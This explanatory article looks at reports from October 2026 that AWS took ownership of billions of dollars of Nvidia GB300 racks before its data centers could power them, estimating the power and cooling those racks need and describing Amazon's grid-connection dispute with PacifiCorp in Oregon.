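# Why Amazon Web Services received Nvidia AI chips before its data centers could power them (October 2026)

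## What was reported in October 2026 and how Amazon answered

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computers in its data centers to other organisations, which pay for the processing and storage they use instead of buying their own machines. In its third-quarter 2026 results, Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales had grown 39.3% in a year, the fastest rate in nearly five years, to an annualised $184 billion.

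Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them. TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs* (August 2026) reports that AWS plans to add 2 million in 2027 and 2028, after an earlier commitment of more than one million. Buyers at this scale receive GPUs in whole cabinets. The cabinet at issue here is Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 (GB300 rack for short), which is liquid-cooled and connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs (general-purpose processors) so that they work as one machine.

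AWS cannot rent out a GB300 rack until workers have installed it in a hall with electricity, cooling and network links, and then tested it. A cloud company can therefore be short of capacity while it has racks waiting to be installed. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) relays a statement by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that AWS has sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027 and has already allocated part of 2028. AWS holds some capacity back for customers who rent without a long contract, though practitioners reported trouble getting even ordinary machines that way.

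### The August emails

In October 2026 the news site Business Insider reported that AWS had received Nvidia AI chips before its data centers could power them. Its sources were internal Amazon emails from August, a recording of a September staff meeting, and people it did not name. *“恭喜你把现金流搞成负的！”亚马逊AI基建烧钱内幕曝光* (Huang 黄, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx, is the earliest detailed account of Business Insider's story and dates it to 19 October. *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) is the fullest account in English.

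The emails concern a new process, Early Rack Receipt, under which AWS takes ownership of finished racks and pays for them before they reach their final data center. AWS staff expected to receive about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks this way at US facilities in August. They projected about $3 billion a month after that "for the foreseeable future", as Sunil quotes one of the emails. At that pace through December, the total for 2026 would be about $17 billion, or about 8% of the $220 billion that Amazon plans to invest across the whole company that year. None of the secondhand reports explains why the August figure is larger than the later ones.

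AWS agreed to be billed earlier because racks are scarce. If no customer has committed to taking finished hardware, the supplier might sell it to someone else, according to *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), a short summary on the German site NRDLY.

Business Insider reported that some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but too little available power, meaning electricity a site can deliver to new racks now, not power under contract for later. It also reported that AWS was storing the finished racks in intermediate warehouses until the sites were ready. According to one of the August emails, at least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing the racks that were on their way. Long Yue (龙) identifies it as a supply-chain team in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

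The coverage called such hardware "dark GPUs", meaning GPUs that someone has bought but that sit idle because of a lack of power or some other obstacle. Jinrongjie's (金融界) *亚马逊豪掷数十亿“锁”英伟达GPU 但因缺电闲置仓库* (2026) gives flawed system design as an example of another obstacle, so the label alone doesn't show that electricity is the problem. The term also has no minimum waiting time, so it applies to a rack that spends nine days in a warehouse as well as one that spends nine months there.

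Microsoft had raised the same problem in November 2025, according to Long Yue. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said power was a bigger problem than any surplus of computing, and acknowledged that Microsoft might have chips in stock that it could not plug in.

### Amazon's reply

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the storage and defended it, saying that Amazon regularly keeps finished hardware near the sites where it will be installed, a practice the industry calls staging. SecurityDog and Huang both report that the company considers this ordinary good practice. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* quotes the phrase "best business practice". According to Huang, the reason is that crews can install nearby racks as soon as the power is ready. The spokesperson also disputed that Amazon as a whole lacks a clear plan for deploying the racks.

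Very little of Amazon's response contradicts the emails. Business Insider attributed the missing forecast to at least one team, and the spokesperson denied a problem across the company, so both statements can be true. But a company-wide plan is of limited use to a team that takes in racks every month and has not seen it. Huang also reports that Prasad Kalyanaraman, the AWS vice president for infrastructure, told the September staff meeting that the company's forecasts changed almost daily. A forecast that changes that often might be little more useful to a warehouse manager than no forecast.

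The defence that staging is routine doesn't address the reported change in ownership. AWS may well have stored finished racks near its sites for years. But according to TechSpot, it used to take ownership only once a finished rack had reached a data center, and the emails describe a change in that practice. The spokesperson's account of the warehouses can therefore be true even if the emails are accurate about who owns, and has paid for, the equipment in them.

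Amazon's reply amounts to a partial admission about electricity, because there is no reason to hold racks ready for when power arrives unless some of them are waiting for it. Amazon does not dispute the $5 billion or the $3 billion in any of these secondhand reports, but that is weak evidence, since the reports are condensed and may have left out a denial.

Ten days after the story, on the earnings call of 29 October, Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up", according to the Associated Press report *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That is about 6,200 chips a day, enough to fill some 86 GB300 racks if all of them were Nvidia's. They are presumably not, because Amazon also installs AI chips of its own design, called Trainium. The installation rate also doesn't show how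 many chips were still in warehouses.

### What rests on what

The relays differ in how carefully they separate Business Insider's sources. Putting the more careful ones together gives the following picture.

| Claim | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| AWS expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August, then about $3 billion a month | Internal email from August |
| At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing them | Internal email from August |
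| Some sites had space but too little available power | Unnamed people, according to Sunil and Huang |
| Amazon's forecasts change almost daily | Kalyanaraman at the September staff meeting |
| Staging near sites is normal, and Amazon has an overall plan | Amazon spokesperson |

The dollar figures are the best documented, though SecurityDog and Huang trace both to a single email. The power shortage, which made the story newsworthy, is less well documented. Long Yue introduces that claim with a general reference to the documents and the recording but does not tie it to a particular email or speaker, and Sunil and Huang both attribute it to people familiar with the matter. Unnamed insiders are often right, and the spokesperson's mention of waiting for power also suggests a shortage. But nobody has published a document in which AWS counts the racks delayed by a lack of power or lists the affected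 sites.

Business Insider seems to have published at least two articles from this material. SecurityDog links to one, headlined *AWS's CFO joked about the financial toll of AI*, which draws on the recording. In the joke, John Felton, the division's chief financial officer, congratulated Kalyanaraman on turning the whole company's free cash flow negative. TechSpot links to a different article, about Nvidia GPUs and power shortages, as its source for the emails.

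The rest of the coverage repeats the original report. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* (2026) appeared on the evening of 21 October, after several Chinese outlets and SecurityDog had already carried the story. Sunil followed on 23 October and TechSpot on 24 October. None of them claims to have seen the emails or heard the recording. The dozen articles in four languages don't independently confirm the story, because they add no evidence to what one newsroom obtained. Amazon's reply also appears to have reached them through that newsroom.

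The secondhand reports contain small errors that don't affect the main claims. Sunil, citing the financial site Benzinga, calls the infrastructure chief "Prashant" Kalyanaraman, but his name is Prasad, as Huang, SecurityDog and Long Yue all write it. Huang gives Amazon's free cash flow for the year to June 2025 as about $1.8 billion, a tenth of the $18.2 billion in Sunil's article. Details found in only one of these reports therefore need checking against another.

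### From a forecast to a pile of chips

The larger distortions are in the headlines. Sunil's says $5 billion worth of servers are sitting idle in warehouses, but the article correctly states that AWS *expected to receive* that amount in August. Long Yue's says billions' worth of Nvidia chips are gathering dust. The IBTimes UK headline says Amazon "can't turn on" the chips, but its summary says only that hardware is reaching AWS before *some* facilities are ready for it.

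Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *亚马逊云服务预计将获得价值50亿美元的英伟达GB300机架* (2026), a one-sentence newsflash published at 02:41 Beijing time on 21 October, said only that AWS expects to obtain $5 billion worth of GB300 racks. Without context, that reads as good news about Nvidia's sales. A longer Eastmoney item that evening, *亚马逊据悉提前接收英伟达AI服务器机架* (2026), included the early-receipt process and the monthly $3 billion. Jinrongjie, by contrast, wrote that large numbers of GPUs could only lie idle, crediting an internal email without naming Business Insider.

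*Milliárdos Nvidia-szállítmány vár az Amazonnál* (2026), from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, mistakenly described deliveries of $3 billion a month as a single further delivery of $3 billion. This makes the programme far smaller than the emails imply, but the article also reported that many GPUs stand unused.

TechSpot also says in its headline that chips are "easy to buy" and power is not. This doesn't fit well with the rest of the story, because AWS would have had little reason to pay early for Nvidia's racks if they were easy to buy. According to Sunil, Business Insider made the more modest claim that a lack of new electricity capacity is one of several bottlenecks that slow some AI data centers.

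Most of these versions confuse the amount of hardware arriving in a month with the amount in storage. The $5 billion is a forecast of how much hardware would come in under the process during one month. The value of the racks waiting at any given moment also depends on how long each one waits. In a steady state, it is the monthly inflow multiplied by the average wait in months. With $3 billion arriving each month, an average wait of one week would leave about $700 million of racks in storage, and a wait of two months would leave $6 billion. The emails, as relayed, are consistent with either wait, though one week could be routine handling of deliveries and two months would suggest a serious planning failure.

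Long Yue's article treats a forecast as an actual amount. It adds August's $5 billion to September's $3 billion and notes that the total equals the value of a batch of Nvidia chips, about $8 billion, that Amazon was trying to sell to outside investors and lease back. The match suggests a connection only if the racks arrived as forecast and went unused. The same article reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the chips in that sale were already running in more than ten data centers across five states.

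No outlet reports how many racks are in the warehouses or how long they stay there. The outlets also don't report whether August's deliveries matched the forecast, or how many of the racks that arrived moved to a powered hall within days.

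## How much power and cooling a delivery of racks needs

An AWS site could have floor space for more racks but lack the electricity or cooling to run them. Traditional racks draw 5 to 15 kW each, according to the trade site DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. A hall built for 200 racks at 10 kW has 2 MW for its computers. GB300 racks draw about 135 kW each, so fourteen would use almost all of that power and leave 186 positions empty. The remaining 110 kW or so could run eleven 10 kW racks, but not a fifteenth GB300.

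### What one rack draws

Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*, the product guide for Lenovo's version of the rack, gives 135 kW as the power to design for and 155 kW as the peak. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists up to 140 kW, and Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 132 kW. Supermicro's figure may be the power available with half the rack's power shelves in reserve, rather than the power the rack consumes, because four of its eight 33 kW shelves supply 132 kW.

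Most of the power goes to the GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* rates each one at 1,400 W, or about 101 kW for all 72. Lenovo Press lists the 36 CPUs at 300 W each, which adds about 11 kW. Switches, network cards, drives, fans and conversion losses account for the rest.

AWS can't solve the problem by spreading one rack's GPUs over ten cabinets, because the copper links that connect them into one machine run through the back of the rack. Nvidia also sells GPUs of the same generation in less dense systems. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a standard rack with ordinary power supplies that holds four B300 systems and draws about 56 kW. That is still nearly four times the top of the traditional range.

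### From the substation to the rack

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and more transformers near the halls reduce it to a few hundred volts. Switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply and cuts off any part that develops a fault.

*AI Reference Design #028*, from the data center power and cooling equipment maker Vertiv, shows the rest of the power chain for a 5 MW hall with 32 GB300 racks. Power passes from a main switchboard through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose stored energy keeps the computers running while backup generators start. Distribution units then split the power among busbars, which are metal conductors that run along the rows. A tap-off box connects each rack to its busbar, and power shelves inside the rack convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts.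 The hall has four parallel lines, each with its own utility feed, generator, switchboard and UPS, and any three can carry the whole load.

The component with the least capacity limits how much equipment a site can run. In Vertiv's hall, three UPS units can supply 6,000 kVA (for servers, roughly the same number of kilowatts), and the computers need 4,992 kW. The margin of about 1,000 kW would cover at most seven more GB300 racks, even if the utility offered the site far more electricity. A fully equipped hall also can't run anything until the substation can supply it.

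The only problem described in the reports about AWS is too little available power, which could mean a failure at any of these points. A site could be waiting for its utility to supply power, or it could have plenty of electricity at the property line but no switchgear to bring it indoors.

Vertiv also warns designers about "stranded power", meaning capacity that a hall has but cannot use, such as the leftover 110 kW in the example above. It advises matching the size of an AI cluster to the blocks in which the building supplies power, but this is hard to do in a hall that predates the racks.

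An operator must also choose whether to reserve power for a rack's normal draw or its peak. A hall with 10 MW for computers could hold 74 GB300 racks at the normal draw of 135 kW, but only 64 at the peak of 155 kW. The peaks matter because thousands of GPUs training a model perform the same step at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together instead of averaging out.

Nvidia has tried to reduce this problem with capacitors in the GB300's power shelves, which charge when demand dips and discharge when it jumps. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that the new shelves cut peak demand on the grid by 30% in a test that trained a language model. The company argues that a data center can therefore plan for closer to average consumption and fit more racks into the same power budget. But the capacitors store only 65 joules per GPU, enough to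 run it at full power for about a twentieth of a second. They smooth rapid swings but don't lower the average draw, so they would be little help to a site that cannot supply 135 kW per rack.

### Removing the heat

Practically all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans pull cold air through the servers from one aisle and blow hot air into another. Once racks become too dense for this, according to StorageReview, the operator must either capture the heat at the rack or use enormous amounts of energy to move air. As early as 2005, IBM began selling a water-cooled rack door that absorbed about 15 kW, more than half the heat of the densest racks of the time.

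A GB300 rack produces nine times as much heat as that door could absorb, and liquid takes most of it straight from the chips. Coolant flows through cold plates, which are sealed metal plates that sit on top of the processors. In the usual arrangement, which Nvidia describes, the warm coolant then goes to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's separate water loop. The coolant returns to the rack, and the building's water carries the heat away. According to Lenovo Press, that water can enter at up to 45°C, so in most climates outdoor coolers can cool it sufficiently for most of the year without chillers, which use a lot of energy.

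Liquid cooling doesn't remove all the heat. Lenovo Press says it removes about 90%, which leaves 13.5 kW per rack for the air, as much as a traditional rack near the top of its range produces. Vertiv's design allows for more heat in the air, about 21 kW per GB300 rack. A hall for these racks therefore needs substantial air cooling as well as liquid cooling.

AWS designed its own liquid-cooling equipment, the In-Row Heat Exchanger. According to TechRadar, the company first looked at existing products while preparing for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. Dave Brown, an AWS vice president, said they would have taken up too much floor space, required major changes to the buildings or used much more water. According to Cloud Wars, the In-Row Heat Exchanger sends coolant through cold plates on the GPUs and removes the heat with arrays of fan coils, which work much like a car radiator. AWS can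 install it in existing data centers as well as new ones.

With a radiator, a hall doesn't need a new water loop running to every rack. The hardware site ServeTheHome describes a similar product from Delta that can release about 150 kW into the room's air. It is meant for halls where a building-wide liquid loop would be hard to add. The hall's air handling still has to remove that heat from the building. If it can remove 2 MW, it can in principle handle fourteen GB300 racks and their radiators, but not forty. AWS's exchanger makes an old hall usable for the new racks, but it doesn't increase the power the hall can deliver or the total heat it can remove.

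AWS doesn't put liquid cooling everywhere. Dave Klusas, who manages its data center cooling systems, told Amazon's news site that the company designed its liquid cooling equipment so that AWS could add it where necessary and avoid the expense elsewhere. The first production unit took 11 months to deliver after a four-month prototype stage. So at any given time, some AWS halls may have space and electricity but lack the liquid cooling to run a GB300 rack.

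Besides liquid cooling, converting an air-cooled hall requires leak detection and new power connections. Each power shelf in Lenovo's rack has its own 60-amp connection, so electricians must bring six or eight of these connections to every rack position. The floor must bear a machine that weighs nearly 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) in its crate, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), on a base that Supermicro lists as 60 cm by 107 cm. Vertiv's hall also has one 14 kW support rack for every GB300 rack, and the support racks need their own space, power and air cooling.

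AWS has some halls that meet all these conditions, because it has rented out GB300 systems since 2 December 2025, when it announced them in *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. It has not published how many such halls it has.

### What a rack costs

Converting AWS's reported spending into megawatts requires a price per rack, which Nvidia does not publish. A commonly used figure is $3.7 million, which ServeTheHome gave as a rough price for the older GB200 rack in *Dell and CoreWeave Show Off First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack* (2025). ServeTheHome expected the GB300 to cost more.

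The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that the largest cloud companies pay about $4 million per rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. This is the best current figure for a buyer of Amazon's size. Data Gravity, a newsletter on the site of the venture capital firm Wing, has better evidence, but for small orders. It reviewed purchase orders in August 2026 and found a price of just under $5 million for these, adding that the largest customers would pay less, so $5 million is a reasonable upper limit for AWS. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives a higher range of $6 million to $6.5 million, but that range comes from one unnamed source, and the orders Data Gravity reviewed contradict it.

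Prices may also have risen since Morgan Stanley made its estimate. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q2 Earnings* that more expensive components, including memory, added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for the year.

### From dollars to megawatts

The conversion takes two steps:

- racks = monthly spending ÷ price per rack
- site power = racks × power per rack × overhead

The overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* shows that its data centers worldwide use, on average, 1.14 times the electricity that reaches their computers. An overhead factor of 1.15 is therefore reasonable, though a site in a hot place may need more on a summer afternoon. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #027* (2025), for a smaller GB300 hall, offers a partial check. Its coolant and air-handling units use 184 kW to serve 2,512 kW of computers, or about 7%,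 before counting chillers and electrical losses.

At the old price of $3.7 million per rack, the projected $3 billion a month buys about 810 racks. At 135 kW each, they draw 109 MW, or about 126 MW with overhead. Twelve months of such deliveries would need about 1.5 GW. A higher price per rack lowers the power needed proportionally, because the same money buys fewer racks. All the figures in this table are estimates.

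| Price per rack | Basis for the price | Racks a month | Site power for one month's racks | Site power for a year's racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.7 million | Older GB200 rack, ServeTheHome | 810 | 126 MW | 1.5 GW |
| $4 million | Morgan Stanley, via Tom's Hardware | 750 | 116 MW | 1.4 GW |
| $5 million | Small orders, Data Gravity | 600 | 93 MW | 1.1 GW |
| $6.25 million | Middle of the range from the unnamed source, Tom's Hardware | 480 | 75 MW | 0.9 GW |

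At $4 million a rack, the $5 billion that AWS staff expected in August would buy 1,250 racks needing about 194 MW. The roughly $17 billion for August to December would buy 4,250 racks needing about 660 MW.

SemiAnalysis independently estimates power consumption at 2.12 kW per GPU, including the processors, network cards and a share of the cooling. That comes to 153 kW per rack, close to the 155 kW calculated here.

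Both numbers are probably too low for a complete installation, because they leave out the support racks. Vertiv's 5 MW hall needs 156 kW of computing power for each GB300 rack when its support racks are included. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* (2025) describes a design for 48 GB300 racks that averages 157 kW per rack. Nvidia's plan for the older GB200 allows 1.2 MW for eight racks, or 150 kW each. Using 156 kW in the formula raises the estimate at $4 million a rack from 116 MW to about 135 MW a month.

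If the $3 billion AWS figure includes networking and other extras, it covers fewer racks than the table shows. Data Gravity calculates that these items raise the cost of a working GB300 rack from about $5 million to about $5.7 million.

The monthly projection also has no end date, so it could come to include racks of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Morgan Stanley expects those racks to cost the largest buyers about $7.8 million each, and Data Gravity puts their power at around 250 kW. On those figures, $3 billion would buy about 385 racks needing 111 MW, almost the same power as for $3 billion of GB300 racks. Price and power per rack both nearly double, so a change of generation would hardly alter how many megawatts AWS must find for each month's spending.

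These totals are large but in proportion to AWS's other activity. The 54,000 GPUs in 750 racks are under a third of the AI chips that Amazon installs in a month at the rate Jassy gave. Three months of deliveries at $4 million a rack would need about 350 MW, and Amazon reports that it added over three times as much data center capacity, more than 1.2 GW, in the last quarter of 2025. But AWS's Trainium chips and ordinary servers also need some of that capacity, and GB300 racks can only go in halls with suitable cooling and heavy enough power feeds.

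## Securing electricity and a grid connection

AWS has to arrange electricity long before it knows which racks will use it. In June 2021 Amazon signed the first study agreements for two campuses in eastern Oregon, more than four years before AWS offered its first GB300 systems. One of those campuses, Litespeed, first got power in late 2025, through a temporary supply.

These dates are public because Amazon took a dispute with the local utility, PacifiCorp, to Oregon's utility regulator. Amazon Data Services (2025), the Amazon company that owns and runs the data centers, filed its complaint on 30 October 2025. PacifiCorp (2025) answered with counterclaims on 19 December. The companies disagree about who is to blame for the delays, but they mostly agree on the steps and dates.

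### From a request to first power

A customer starts by telling the utility how many megawatts it wants, where, and by when. In Oregon, the customer can't choose its utility, because the state gives each one an exclusive territory and requires it to serve everyone there. Filing a request costs little compared with building a data center campus, so developers often file several for one project and later drop most of them. This makes it hard for utilities to tell which requests to build for.

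Engineers then carry out a load study, in which they model the network with the new demand added and look for lines and transformers that it would overload. Amazon paid PacifiCorp for this study, preliminary designs and cost estimates under the first of three contracts. Studies go out of date as other customers join the network and plans change. PacifiCorp says it had already signed the final contract for Specialized, the first of the Oregon campuses, when it found that the full load would need another substation and another 230-kilovolt line.

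The second contract covers detailed engineering and orders for equipment with long delivery times. The customer pays the estimated cost in advance, which discourages speculative requests. The third contract commits the utility to build the connection and supply increasing amounts of power on a schedule. In return, the customer pays the actual construction cost and a minimum bill that applies even if it uses less power than it reserved.

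| Campus | First contract (study) | Second contract (engineering and equipment) | Third contract (construction and supply) | Supply in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | June 2021 | October 2021 | July 2022 | Running, below the contracted amount |
| Litespeed | June 2021 | February 2022 | May 2023 | Temporary power only |
| Pivot | August 2021 | October 2021, then December 2023 | None | None |
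| Gray | October 2022 | December 2023 | None | None |

Specialized took 13 months to go from the first contract to the third, and Litespeed took 23. Pivot and Gray had no right to any power at the end of 2025, although Amazon had been paying for engineering work on both.

Construction can take longer than the paperwork. For Litespeed, PacifiCorp had to build two substations and a 500-kilovolt line, and a neighbouring utility, Portland General Electric (PGE), had to expand one of its substations. PacifiCorp also needed land and easements (rights to run lines across other people's property), which took from May 2023 to February 2025 to acquire. One owner held all but one of the parcels, and PacifiCorp says it had no good alternative route.

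Securing a grid connection can even involve a railway. *Case Docket Details* (2024), from Washington State's utility regulator (UTC), lists an agreement among PacifiCorp, Amazon and BNSF Railway concerning Amazon land in Umatilla County, Oregon. PacifiCorp had an easement there for a substation and was acquiring others for power lines.

Amazon had to give PacifiCorp a levelled site for the campus substation at Litespeed, which it did in March 2025. A completed substation can still lack a full supply, because PacifiCorp also needs electricity to send through it. PacifiCorp bought rights to move power over other organisations' lines for both Specialized and Litespeed, and it says it may need more generation as well.

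Utilities usually supply power to a big campus in stages. The first may be bridging power, a smaller temporary supply that lets the customer begin work while the permanent connection is being built. Litespeed received bridging power about four and a half years after its first contract. PacifiCorp expected the permanent supply about 15 months later than the contract had specified.

As in Oregon, grid connections are slow in Northern Virginia, where AWS has its largest cluster of data centers. Dominion Energy, which serves the area, warned in 2024 that large new sites there might wait up to seven years.

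### Contracted power and usable power

A site may have far less power available than its contract promises, because utilities often agree to supply the power in steps over several years as they finish lines and substations. The utility may also have the right to interrupt part of the supply when the grid is short of power, which is called curtailment.

Suppose AWS has a contract for 200 MW at a site where the equipment completed so far can deliver only 80 MW, and the utility may cut 30 MW of that on hot afternoons. Each GB300 rack needs about 155 kW of site power, so the full contract would support about 1,290 racks. The site could run about 520 of them now, but only about 320 year-round without interruption. A buyer who ordered racks for the full contract would have about 770 in storage, even if the utility had met all its commitments.

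Long Yue, relaying Business Insider, reports that AWS has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk". It tracks transmission bottlenecks, demands for curtailment, and use-it-or-lose-it terms, under which Amazon can lose grid capacity it has already obtained if a project misses its milestones.

Utilities use such terms to stop customers from reserving capacity that they don't need yet. Under these terms, AWS can lose electricity as well as time if a building is late. AWS may also have a reason to keep racks nearby, because if an allocation depends on how quickly a site's consumption rises, a shortage of servers could endanger the allocation. Reporters covering the story haven't said whether AWS's contracts work that way.

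The dashboard is good evidence that AWS doesn't treat secured power as certain, but any careful company with hundreds of power contracts would monitor them. The secondhand reports don't give the number of sites or megawatts that AWS has marked as at risk, or link any dashboard entry to the racks in the warehouses.

The research company Cleanview estimates that Amazon has 13.9 GW of data center capacity operating in the US, 69% more than Microsoft and about twice as much as Google or Meta. Cleanview counts another 44 GW for Amazon in development across 16 states. For comparison, *Discussing data centers' grid impacts with Amazon Web Services* (Testa, 2026) puts the grid power supplied to large, leased and crypto-mining data centers across the US at about 64.4 GW in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020.

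The 44 GW is the capacity of projects in development, not electricity that AWS can already use. Such a project may be anything from a site with a study agreement to a building that lacks only its last transformer. All four Oregon campuses were in development for years in the ordinary sense, and two still had no supply contract at the end of that time. Developers also cancel projects or build them smaller than planned. According to Long Yue, only about 5 GW of the 16 GW of US data centers planned for 2026 was under construction by April, and about half of the planned projects faced cancellation or delay.

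Amazon added a little over 1.2 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, it would need about nine years to build 44 GW, even if every project went ahead.

The racks that AWS expected between August and December 2026 need roughly 660 MW, less than 5% of Amazon's 13.9 GW of operating capacity in the US. Existing servers already use much of that capacity, so the total doesn't show how much power AWS has to spare. Amazon could have enough electricity overall and still be short at the sites with halls ready for GB300 racks.

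### Amazon's complaint against PacifiCorp

Amazon alleged that PacifiCorp was supplying much less power than promised to Specialized and none to Litespeed, and had refused to complete contracts for Pivot and Gray. It said the shortfall had forced it to limit operations at the first two campuses. Amazon asked the Oregon Public Utility Commission either to make PacifiCorp deliver the power or to remove the campuses from PacifiCorp's territory so that another utility could serve them.

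PacifiCorp denied breaking its contracts. It said that Specialized never used its full allowance in 2024 or 2025, that Amazon never told it the campus needed more, and that PacifiCorp could have supplied the full amount due at the time. If that is true, Amazon had contracted for power at Specialized that it wasn't ready to use.

Low consumption doesn't settle the question, though, because a customer that doubts it will get more power has good reason not to install more servers, so its consumption would stay low in either case. The two companies met weekly from 2022, and notes from those meetings might show whether Amazon asked for more power. The megawatt figures are blacked out in the public filings, so outsiders can't compare what PacifiCorp promised with what Specialized used.

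The evidence is clearer for Litespeed, where PacifiCorp admits it had delivered no power when Amazon filed its complaint. PacifiCorp began supplying bridging power within the next seven weeks, and says it could have started sooner if Amazon had been ready. It also says it agreed to provide more bridging power than the contract required.

Amazon's late start on the substation site probably contributed to the 15-month delay, but it doesn't look like the main cause. PacifiCorp blames part of the delay on Amazon, whose contractor had not begun levelling the site in January 2025 because it was waiting for Amazon's approval. But PacifiCorp also says it didn't finish acquiring easements until February. Amazon handed over the site on 18 March. The project also can't enter full service until PGE finishes its substation work, which now determines the expected date.

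PacifiCorp's schedules slipped from the start. It signed the Litespeed contract in May 2023, and by June it was sending Amazon schedules with a later date than the contract's. PacifiCorp presents this as proof that Amazon knew the contract dates were unrealistic, but it also suggests that PacifiCorp had agreed to dates it could not meet. The June schedule was a better guide than the contract for planning rack deliveries.

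A delay at one site can spread to others. Pivot's connection relies on some of the upgrades planned for Specialized, and Gray's relies on upgrades for both Specialized and Pivot. Pivot and Gray also depend on a 500-kilovolt line that Idaho Power is building from Boardman in Oregon to Hemingway in Idaho. Litespeed needs the same line for its backup supply, as well as another new substation and 30 more miles of 500-kilovolt line.

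In early 2024 PacifiCorp proposed replacing the separate agreements with one contract for all four campuses. Amazon and PacifiCorp were still negotiating more than a year later, in June 2025, when Oregon passed House Bill 3546, the POWER Act, which requires data centers to bear the cost of serving them. In July PacifiCorp made what it called its last, best and final offer, which Amazon did not accept.

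Amazon sees the proposed contract as an attempt to make it give up rights it already had at Specialized and Litespeed. PacifiCorp says the old process could not handle so much load so quickly, and that the new law prevents it from signing contracts on the old terms. Both explanations are plausible. Amazon began asking for power at these sites four years before the law existed.

Amazon and PacifiCorp also disagree about tax. When a customer pays for a utility's new equipment, the payment can count as taxable income for the utility. In April 2024, after both supply contracts were signed, PacifiCorp adopted a policy of adding 32.6% to large construction payments to cover this tax. Amazon refused to pay the charge under those contracts. PacifiCorp argues that the contracts already cover it as an actual cost, and that Amazon accepted the policy in two smaller Litespeed agreements in early 2025.

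PacifiCorp also asked the regulator to dismiss Amazon's request to leave its territory, arguing that it had no legal basis. Latitude Media's *Amazon is acquiring one of the world’s biggest solar storage projects* described the case as still under way in early 2026.

The commission has since settled a related question in a separate proceeding. In September 2026, the consumer group Oregon CUB announced a deal on data center costs in PacifiCorp's territory (*Agreement Reached on Pacific Power Data Center Protections*), and the commission approved the new framework in November. The commission's announcement, *PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs* (2026), concerns future agreements and doesn't mention a ruling on Amazon's complaint.

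The dispute shows that AWS has had buildings waiting for power and considered the problem serious enough for legal action. It is unclear whether GB300 racks were waiting for these campuses in August 2026, because the complaint predates the leaked emails by ten months and none of the reports on the emails names a site in Oregon.

### What AWS can do when the grid is late

A cloud company can generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, gas engines or fuel cells. The cost can be modest next to the value of the racks. If generators cost $2,000 per kW to buy and install, a 100 MW plant would cost $200 million to build. Fuel would cost about $32 million a year if the plant burned 9 million BTU of gas per megawatt-hour at $4 per million BTU. The plant could run around 640 GB300 racks, worth about $2.6 billion at $4 million each. Spare generators and maintenance would add to the bill,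 but the company might still choose to pay it rather than leave the racks unused.

A data center that generates its own power from gas needs a pipeline with spare capacity, generators that can arrive before the grid connection is ready, and permits to emit pollution. In October 2026 Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered a pause on air and water permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026). The city and county of Umatilla have asked a court to lift the pause. While it lasts, on-site gas power is a poor way to avoid grid delays in Oregon.

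Amazon had already abandoned a similar plan to power Oregon data centers with natural gas fuel cells, according to KUOW's *Troublemakers win the day but questions remain after Amazon drops pipeline plans*. Some Amazon employees welcomed the decision because of the emissions the plan would have caused.

Amazon could also build its own solar farms and batteries. In early 2026 it won a bankruptcy auction for Sunstone, a project in Morrow County, Oregon, planned to have 1.2 GW of solar power and 1.2 GW of storage. Its winning bid was $83 million, about the price of 21 GB300 racks. The project was fully permitted but construction had not started, so Amazon would still have to pay for the solar panels and batteries.

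Sunstone can't solve a shortage in 2026. Its developer planned to finish the first of six 200 MW phases by November 2027, and Latitude Media reports that the whole project could take at least a decade. A solar farm might average a quarter of its maximum output over a year, so the first phase would supply about 50 MW on average and none at night. The project also needs the grid. It has a staged connection agreement with the local electric cooperative, but it had only requested some of the transmission service it needs.

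Batteries can be useful without a solar farm if grid power falls short for only a few hours at a time. A 100 MW battery that stores 400 MWh can replace 100 MW of grid power for four hours before it has to recharge. That could cover a hot afternoon when the utility orders a site to cut consumption. But if a site is short of 100 MW all day because its substation is unfinished, the same battery would run out after four hours, and the site would have no spare power to recharge it.

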